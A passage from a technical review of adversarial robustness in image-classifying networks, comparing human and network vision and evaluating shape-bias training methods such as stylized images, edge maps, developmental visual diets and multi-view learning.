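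*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also informally reports people misreading pictures at the usual attack size. Most of an audience shown a picture of a house with changes of up to 8 called it a road, as the network had. This is weak evidence because the demonstration used only two pictures and a short list of labels.

People and robust networks can share features and still draw different boundaries between categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used a program to generate photograph-like images and selected those that two robust networks confidently labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a garbage truck. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and each of the 1,008 pictures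 was judged by ten people.

The four networks matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The networks' figures look worse than they are, because the two networks in each pair gave opposite answers to every picture. Exactly one of the two matched each person's answer, so the average over the four networks had to be close to 50%. One network could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

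Seventeen other robust networks, which Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust networks disagreed about these pictures, so agreement on ordinary photographs is probably higher. Even so, a network can clearly resist small changes without classifying unusual pictures as people do.

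### What a fair comparison requires

An attacker who knows a network's weights can use them to compute an attack, but nobody can do this for a person. So people have only faced *transferred attacks*, which an attacker computes for a network in the hope that they will also fool a person.

People should therefore be compared with a network that also faces a transferred attack, because otherwise it would be easy to exaggerate the difference. Gaziv and colleagues used a second network of the same type, trained from different random starting weights. People needed alterations about twice as large as this network did to make a similar share of errors.

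This comparison still favours people, because the second network is much more like the first than a person is. Similarity can greatly affect whether an attack transfers. Nakkiran's specially designed attack, for example, almost always fooled its target but hardly ever had its intended effect on a newly trained network. A test using only that attack would have made the new network look almost immune. People's resistance to transferred attacks therefore doesn't show that they would resist an attack computed for them.

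Viewing time raises a similar problem. Elsayed and colleagues used brief displays partly to limit recurrent processing, the brain's feedback from later stages of vision to earlier ones. They suggest that this feedback may protect people who have longer to look. Or those people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that can't be found using networks without feedback. Short displays don't make people and networks equivalent either. In *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) concluded that people and networks differ in which images they find difficult from an early stage of visual processing.

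Chaz Firestone's 2020 article *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* distinguishes performance, which is what a person or machine does in a particular test, from competence, which is the underlying knowledge or ability. Someone who misreads a sign without her glasses, for example, still knows how to read. As Veerabadran and colleagues put it, differences between people and networks may reflect limits on their ability to show what they know rather than differences in what they know.

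Zhou and Firestone had already applied this reasoning to the altered panda. The alteration is often too small to change any pixel value on a monitor, so a person may see exactly the original picture. If so, their failure to see a gibbon is not evidence of how people categorise animals.

Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes. People see these changes but ignore them. Elsayed and colleagues' results support the reply. Five of their ten networks were trained with the layer that imitates the eye's blur. The attack still reduced two of these, versions of ResNet and Inception, to zero accuracy. Limited eyesight may protect people from the faintest alterations, but this kind of blur doesn't protect a network when the attacker takes it into account.

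The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues more broadly that critics hold machines to standards that people would fail. As the education writer Stephen Downes summarises their case, the critics say networks are unlike human minds because they are data-hungry, brittle and inscrutable, and exploit loopholes instead of learning real solutions. Of these charges, the first two matter for robustness.

Buckner's objection is strong against the usual criticism that networks need far more data than people, which leaves out the years a child has spent looking at things. The best reply is to count that experience too. Even by Huber and colleagues' highest estimate of what people see, the network that matched teenagers on distorted pictures had received about nine times as many images as the teenagers had. So the criticism still holds for that network, though the gap is much smaller than the usual comparison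 suggests.

Nobody can attack a person directly, which supports Buckner's position on brittleness. His critics can answer that the same transferred attack, with changes of only 2, swayed a network far more than it swayed people. That is good evidence that people don't share the particular weaknesses of ordinary networks, but much weaker evidence that they have no comparable weaknesses of their own, because finding those would take an accurate model of human vision. Robust networks are closer to such a model than ordinary ones are, and Gaziv and colleagues, who used them, regard the effects they found as a lower bound.

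## Training networks with human-like biases

The last step of the argument is that networks with human biases would be robust. Researchers can test this by giving a network such a bias and checking whether it does better on pictures that are distorted or altered to fool it. They have tried removing texture from the training pictures, imitating an infant's developing eyesight, and showing a network the same scene from several viewpoints.

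Most of these methods make networks rely more on shape, and most also improve their performance on distorted images. But larger gains in shape use don't consistently bring larger gains in robustness, and the evidence about adversarial attacks comes from image changes far smaller than those usually tested.

### Photographs repainted as paintings

After finding that ResNet-50 relied more on texture than on shape, Geirhos and colleagues tried to reverse this bias by making texture useless for classification. They used a program to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. A repainted lemur, for example, kept its outline but had brushstrokes in place of fur.

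The repainting removed most of the local cues. After training on repainted pictures, a BagNet restricted to regions of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct category among its top five for only 10.0% of them, down from 70.0% with ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with the same training reached 79.0%.

Training on repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's cue-conflict score from 22% to 81%. The network also performed better under almost every distortion tested, such as noise and reduced contrast, although it had not trained on any of them. The exception was blur, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest this is because the paintings had filled the training pictures with fine detail, which blur removes.

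The network with the new preference was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its first guess was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% after ordinary training. Training on both kinds of picture, then briefly on ordinary photographs alone, raised accuracy to 76.7%. The resulting network was also better than the original at locating objects in a scene.

Geirhos and colleagues interpreted these results as showing the advantages of recognising objects by shape. But repainting both makes texture uninformative and exposes the network to a much wider range of colours and surfaces. Either change could have made the network more robust.

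### More shape without more robustness

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two changes by using an edge-detecting network to turn photographs into *edge maps*, white outlines on a black background. Like repainting, this removes texture, but it adds no new styles.

They trained versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on about 26,000 pictures from 20 ImageNet categories. Most versions trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on a mixture of those pictures and ordinary photographs. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in that accuracy can't explain any difference in how well they handled corrupted pictures.

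For some networks, including the one trained on edge maps, the researchers also scrambled style inside the network. If $X_i$ records how strongly feature $i$ responds at each place in the picture, with average $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, they replaced it with

$$\hat X_i=\hat\sigma_i\,\frac{X_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\hat\mu_i,$$

where $\hat\sigma_i$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1 and $\hat\mu_i$ one between −1 and 1. The average and spread of a feature carry much of a picture's style. Changing them at random leaves the network with information about where a feature is strong or weak, which depends more on shape.

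The table gives each network's answers to 100 cue-conflict pictures and its average accuracy under the 15 corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's test. The cue-conflict scores are calculated from the two columns before them.

| First training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Cue-conflict score | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
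| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network but was slightly less accurate on corrupted pictures. The network that was most accurate on corrupted pictures had the lowest cue-conflict score of the five trained on altered pictures.

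Mummadi and colleagues say edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than repainted photographs, but that depends on the measure. Edge maps led to more shape answers, while repainted photographs led to a higher cue-conflict score because the network trained on them gave hardly any texture answers. The conclusion holds with either measure, since accuracy on corrupted pictures across the six networks has almost no correlation with the number of shape answers (−0.04) and only a weak one with the score (0.41), which could easily be due to chance.

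The researchers conclude that repainting works as *data augmentation* (altering training pictures to make them more varied) and that the stronger preference for shape is a by-product. As evidence, they report that styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. They also report the same pattern with 200 categories and with several other networks.

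A defender of the argument could reply that an edge map is a poor imitation of how people see shape. Noise adds false edges and blur removes real ones, so a network that looks for thin outlines may lose them in a degraded picture where people can still find the shape. The experiment shows that a preference for shape isn't enough to make a network robust to distortion. The network might also need people's ability to detect shape under poor conditions.

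Another experiment in the same study suggests that ordinary networks already compute many of the features they need but give them too little weight. Mummadi and colleagues took the network trained on photographs and adjusted only the numbers that scale and shift its features, leaving the filters unchanged. Adjusting these numbers on blurred pictures raised accuracy on such pictures from 43% to 77%. Adjusting them on repainted pictures raised the number of shape answers on a larger set of 400 cue-conflict pictures from 63 to 130. The network saw the distortion during each adjustment, so these aren't gains in robustness to new conditions.

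### A developmental visual diet

Newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25 and used them to alter training pictures. The network's simulated age rises with each pass through the training set, and the pictures become sharper, higher in contrast and more colourful as this age increases. They call this a *developmental visual diet*. They always tested the networks on unaltered pictures.

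The blur depends on visual acuity, written as a fraction. A person with an acuity of 20/600 has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal vision sees from 600 feet. For a picture $w$ pixels wide and an acuity of $x$, the program averages each pixel with its neighbours over a distance of about

$$\sigma(w,x)=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}$$

pixels. In a picture 224 pixels wide, this is about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600, enough to erase a face, and 0.3 pixels at 20/20, which makes no visible difference.

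To reduce contrast, the program treats a picture as a sum of waves, which are regular stripes of different widths and directions. It deletes every wave weaker than a threshold:

$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(|t/\lambda|,\,1)}.$$

Here $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$ affects how quickly it falls. With $\beta=0.0001$, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power when sensitivity is near zero, and deletes nothing at full sensitivity.

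Colour comes from mixing each picture with a grey copy of itself:

$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{gray}}+S_t\,I_{\text{RGB}},$$

where $S_t$ rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

Lu and colleagues tried different settings on a collection of 280,000 pictures and chose three versions of the diet. They then used the same settings on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. All the networks went through the pictures 300 times. In the fast version, each pass adds four months to the simulated age, which reaches 25 years after 75 passes. The medium version takes 150 passes to reach that age, and the slow version takes all 300.

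On ecoset, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a cue-conflict score of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fast diet raised the score to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. The medium diet raised the score to 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. The researchers chose the slow diet for its use of shape rather than its accuracy, and its score reached 0.90, the same as four-year-old children. The medium diet also greatly increased shape bias in eight other architectures.

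The slow diet produced the highest score among the networks in the comparison, although the picture-generating program Imagen had already scored 99% in earlier work. It also improved results on a test of 6,874 pictures in which a scene, such as a forest or a market, forms a hidden shape, such as a cat or a teapot. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on repainted pictures in 14.3%, and one trained on the slow diet in 36.2%. Unlike a higher cue-conflict score, this gain can't come merely from getting worse at recognising texture.

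The diet network also beat GPT-4o and other models that accept both pictures and text on the same test, but this comparison is weak. The researchers write that they explicitly prompted these models to look for the shape, yet the instruction in their methods was only to choose the best of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A model that named something in the visible scene was following that instruction.

### Order and contrast

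The diet might work only because it varies the training pictures, as repainting does. To test this, Lu and colleagues kept the same levels of blur, contrast and colour but presented them in random order. From a simulated age of about 20 months, the network trained in the natural order preferred shape more strongly than the one trained in random order. The order therefore affects how much the network relies on shape. The researchers report this control only for shape and texture choices, so it doesn't show whether a shuffled diet would have made the network just as robust.

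They also trained networks on each part of the diet separately. With developing contrast alone, the cue-conflict score was 0.73, close to the 0.85 for all three parts together in this experiment. Developing acuity alone gave only 0.41, and adding colour to acuity gave 0.44. Earlier work on simulated infant vision had concentrated on blur, which had the smaller effect here. They trained only one network per condition, but a difference of 0.3 is probably too large to come from chance variation between training runs.

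The likely reason is that a picture's strongest waves carry its overall layout, while many of the weak ones carry surface texture. Blur removes only fine waves, whereas the contrast threshold removes weak waves of any width, including broad ones that add little beyond a uniform texture.

Contrast was also the most important part of the diet for robustness. This is consistent with the idea that using shape makes networks robust. But the contrast threshold also removes faint patterns that happen to predict the label, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute many adversarial examples to such patterns. The diet could therefore make a network more robust even if its use of shape contributes nothing, and none of the experiments distinguishes between these two explanations.

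The threshold is only a rough model of an infant's eyesight. It depends on the strongest wave in each picture, so a dim scene and a bright one lose the same proportion of their waves. Lu and colleagues, who call it an approximate abstraction, got similar results with smoother versions and with one that treats wide and narrow stripes differently.

The medium diet clearly made the network better at recognizing distorted pictures. The researchers tested 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. At high strengths, the network was about twice as accurate as an ordinary one under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when picture quality was reduced, for example by deleting pixels. As blur increased, its accuracy on objects and faces also fell at about the same rate as people's. The blur result is the least surprising, because the network had trained on heavily blurred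 pictures. The noise results are better evidence, since the diet contains no noise.

### How strong the attacks were

Lu and colleagues also claim that the diet protects networks against adversarial attacks. Their strongest test was a *projected gradient attack*, which changes the picture in many small steps and resets any pixel value that goes past a set limit back to that limit. With the largest changes the study allowed, an ordinary network classified 11% of the pictures correctly and the diet network 39%. Against the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, the figures were 17% and 40%.

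The projected gradient attack could change any pixel value by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is about 31 times as large. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, and 0.001 is about a quarter of the step from one level to the next, so saving the attacked picture in such a file would usually erase the attack.

The result shows that the diet makes a network less sensitive to tiny computed changes, but not that the network would classify pictures correctly under a standard attack. If the network's scores change roughly in proportion to the size of the attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation suggests, an attack at the usual limit would move them about 31 times as far as one at 0.001. The network already misclassifies 61% of pictures at 0.001, so it would get very few right at the usual limit. This is only an estimate,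 because Lu and colleagues report no test at that limit and none with AutoAttack.

They also describe the diet as protecting against "black-box" attacks. The term normally refers to attacks by someone who can't see the network's weights but can, for instance, try many altered pictures and watch how the answers change. The study used three kinds of random noise, including the salt-and-pepper noise that Huber and colleagues showed to children. The noise wasn't designed to fool a particular network, so these tests measure robustness to distortion. At the highest noise level, the diet network was about 50% more accurate than an ordinary one under two kinds of noise and three times as accurate under salt-and-pepper noise.

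For comparison, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained control networks against projected gradient attacks with limits of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These controls did well against the computed attacks, but the diet network was about twice as accurate under strong salt-and-pepper noise. The researchers conclude that the diet gives more general robustness. A narrower reading fits the data better, which is that adversarial training helps against computed attacks and the diet helps against distortion. The study didn't use strong enough attacks to show how much the diet helps against computed attacks.

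The diet did need much less computing. Adversarial training took 4.62 times as long, because of the attacks it has to compute.

But the diet did not reduce the number of examples. Three hundred passes through 280,000 to 1.5 million pictures amount to 84 million to 450 million labelled presentations. Huber and colleagues' highest estimate for children aged four to six was 254 million fixations, hardly any of which came with an object's name. The study therefore tests whether human-like training makes a network robust, not whether it lets a network learn from as little data as a child does.

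### Developing eyesight without labels

Another group combined a similar diet with much less data and no labels. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, began with videos that circle around single objects, such as cups and toy trains. Their diet, which they call CATDiet, has three parts:

- Colour rises in five stages, from pictures that are mostly grey to nearly full colour.
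- Blur falls in five stages, from a spread of 4 pixels to none.
- The network learns to produce similar features for neighbouring frames, because an object that turns slowly in view remains the same object.

The researchers measured robustness by *corruption error*. For a corruption $c$ at strength $s$, let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that a network gets wrong. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

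averaged over 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

They varied the order more thoroughly than Lu and colleagues did, and measured its effect on robustness. With the colour schedule alone, one ResNet had a corruption error of 84.8% in the natural order, 87.3% in random order, 90.8% with full colour throughout and 94.1% in reverse. Including greyish pictures, even in random order, gave most of the improvement over full colour, and the natural order added a little more. The reversed network may have done worst because it ended its training on nearly grey pictures and then faced coloured ones. Combining all three parts of the diet lowered the error to 72.0%.

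For a more realistic test, Cai and colleagues used about 35,000 frames from the head-camera recordings of S, the child whose video Vong and colleagues used. The networks spent the first 30% of their training on the infant diet and the rest on ordinary sharp pictures, still learning to match neighbouring frames. The researchers tried two methods of learning without labels, SimCLR and DINO, each with a convolutional network and a transformer. They then used labelled frames to train a simple classifier on each network's features. In the table, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for the diet.

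| Network | Accuracy on clean frames | Corruption error | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 48.8% → 54.5% | 86.9% → 79.0% | 19.8% → 29.1% |
| SimCLR, convolutional | 54.9% → 63.0% | 85.7% → 77.1% | 41.1% → 45.1% |
| DINO, transformer | 54.6% → 55.1% | 79.6% → 76.0% | 19.1% → 19.2% |
| DINO, convolutional | 52.6% → 59.9% | 91.8% → 80.4% | 19.3% → 24.0% |

The diet reduced corruption error in all four networks. Part of the gain comes from better recognition in general, because corruption error also falls when a network gets better at recognising clean pictures. The exception is the DINO transformer, whose accuracy on clean frames barely changed, so its lower corruption error is a gain in robustness itself. Its shape score didn't change either, which supports Mummadi and colleagues' view that robustness to distortion doesn't have to come from using shape.

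Cai and colleagues describe the resulting preference for shape as human-like, but all four scores are below 50%, which means the networks still mostly chose texture. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, though the comparison is rough because the networks' scores come from only three object categories and were calculated slightly differently.

The ordinary networks also lacked the training on neighbouring frames, so the table can't show whether the developing eyesight or the continuous video contributed more. The shuffled controls for these longer runs are also hard to interpret. In one run with 50 object categories, the shuffled network recognised only 16.8% of clean pictures, compared with about 80% for both the diet and ordinary training. Its low score seems to reflect a failure of training rather than the importance of order. The study did not test adversarial attacks.

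### Learning from several viewpoints

Neighbouring video frames give a network a little information about three-dimensional shape, and Cai and colleagues' networks became better at judging which of two objects was nearer. Bonnen and colleagues studied networks that learn about depth directly. During training, such a network receives several pictures of one scene taken from different places and has to estimate where the camera was for each picture and how far away each point in it is.

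The best of them, VGGT, also estimates how confident it is about each distance. Leaving out a term that keeps neighbouring distances consistent, the penalty for a point with error $e$ and confidence $c$ is

$$c\,|e|-\alpha\log c,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. High confidence makes an error costly, while the second part penalises low confidence. The penalty is smallest when $c=\alpha/|e|$, so the network learns to be confident where it expects small errors.

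Bonnen and colleagues used this confidence to test VGGT without further training. In each trial, a person or the network had to find the odd one out among three pictures, two of which showed the same object from different sides. The objects included chairs, cars and meaningless abstract forms. A program gave VGGT the pictures in pairs. Two views of one object should produce high confidence because they fit together as a single solid thing, so the program chose the picture whose pairs produced the lowest confidence.

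VGGT scored 83.0% and more than 300 people averaged 78.9%, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect performance scores 100%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. DINOv2, which learned from separate pictures and supplies VGGT's input, scored 28.5%. This somewhat exaggerates the gap between the two networks, because VGGT processed the pictures together while DINOv2 processed each one alone. People were also less accurate on trials where VGGT was less confident, with 92.5% correct where it was most confident and 63.0% where it was least confident.

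VGGT has a general-purpose architecture with no built-in assumptions about objects or geometry, so its success is evidence against the idea that a learner needs an inborn concept of objects to perceive three-dimensional shape. But its training included measured depths and camera positions, which are more exact than what a child gets from two eyes and a sense of movement. Three other networks with similar training fell short of human performance, so training on several viewpoints is not always enough to reach it.

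Bonnen and colleagues didn't test VGGT on distorted or adversarially altered pictures. A network that perceives 3D shape as accurately as people do would be worth testing this way, because its use of shape doesn't depend on removing texture from its training pictures.

### Adversarial training and the use of shape

Researchers can also make a network robust to attacks and then check whether it has become more like people. Adversarial training does make networks more like people in some respects. Attacks computed with adversarially trained networks can change what people see, and these networks' perceptual manifolds have fewer dimensions.

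Adversarial training does much less to make networks use shape. Lu and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network had a lower cue-conflict score than all three diet versions, and its score was far below the human range. Its features grouped the pictures with hidden shapes mainly by scene, as an ordinary network's do, while the diet networks' features grouped them by shape. Adversarial training also hardly helped with Doshi and colleagues' anagrams.

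An adversarially trained network therefore seems to rely on patterns that people can see, but not to combine them as people do. This also fits Reznik and colleagues' finding that robust networks and people often disagree about unusual pictures. A network can resist attacks of the usual size without using overall shape as people do.

The table sets the methods side by side. A dash means that the studies here report no test.

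| Training | Data | Use of shape | Distorted pictures | Computed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repainted photographs | 1.3 million labelled pictures | Cue-conflict score from 22% to 81% | Better with most distortions, worse with blur | – |
| Edge maps | About 26,000 labelled pictures | Four times as many shape answers | Slightly worse on average | – |
| Developmental visual diet | 0.28 to 1.5 million labelled pictures | Score from 0.34 to between 0.70 and 0.90 | Two to four times as accurate at high strengths | From 11% to 39% correct, with changes of up to 0.001 |
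| Infant diet on S's video | About 35,000 frames, with labels only for the final classifier | Little or no gain in three networks, about nine points in one | Corruption error lower by 4 to 11 points | – |
| Several viewpoints | Large collections with measured depth and camera positions | Human accuracy on solid shape | – | – |
| Adversarial training | Same pictures as the visual diet, but 4.62 times its computing time | Far below people | Mostly no better than the visual diet, except with compressed pictures | Good against attacks like those in training |

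These studies used different networks, pictures and measures, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. Its second column also doesn't show how much data each method saves. To measure that, researchers would have to find out how many more pictures an ordinary network needs to do equally well, or teach each trained network a new category from one or two examples. None of these studies did either, so they didn't test whether networks made more robust in this way also need fewer examples to learn a new category.
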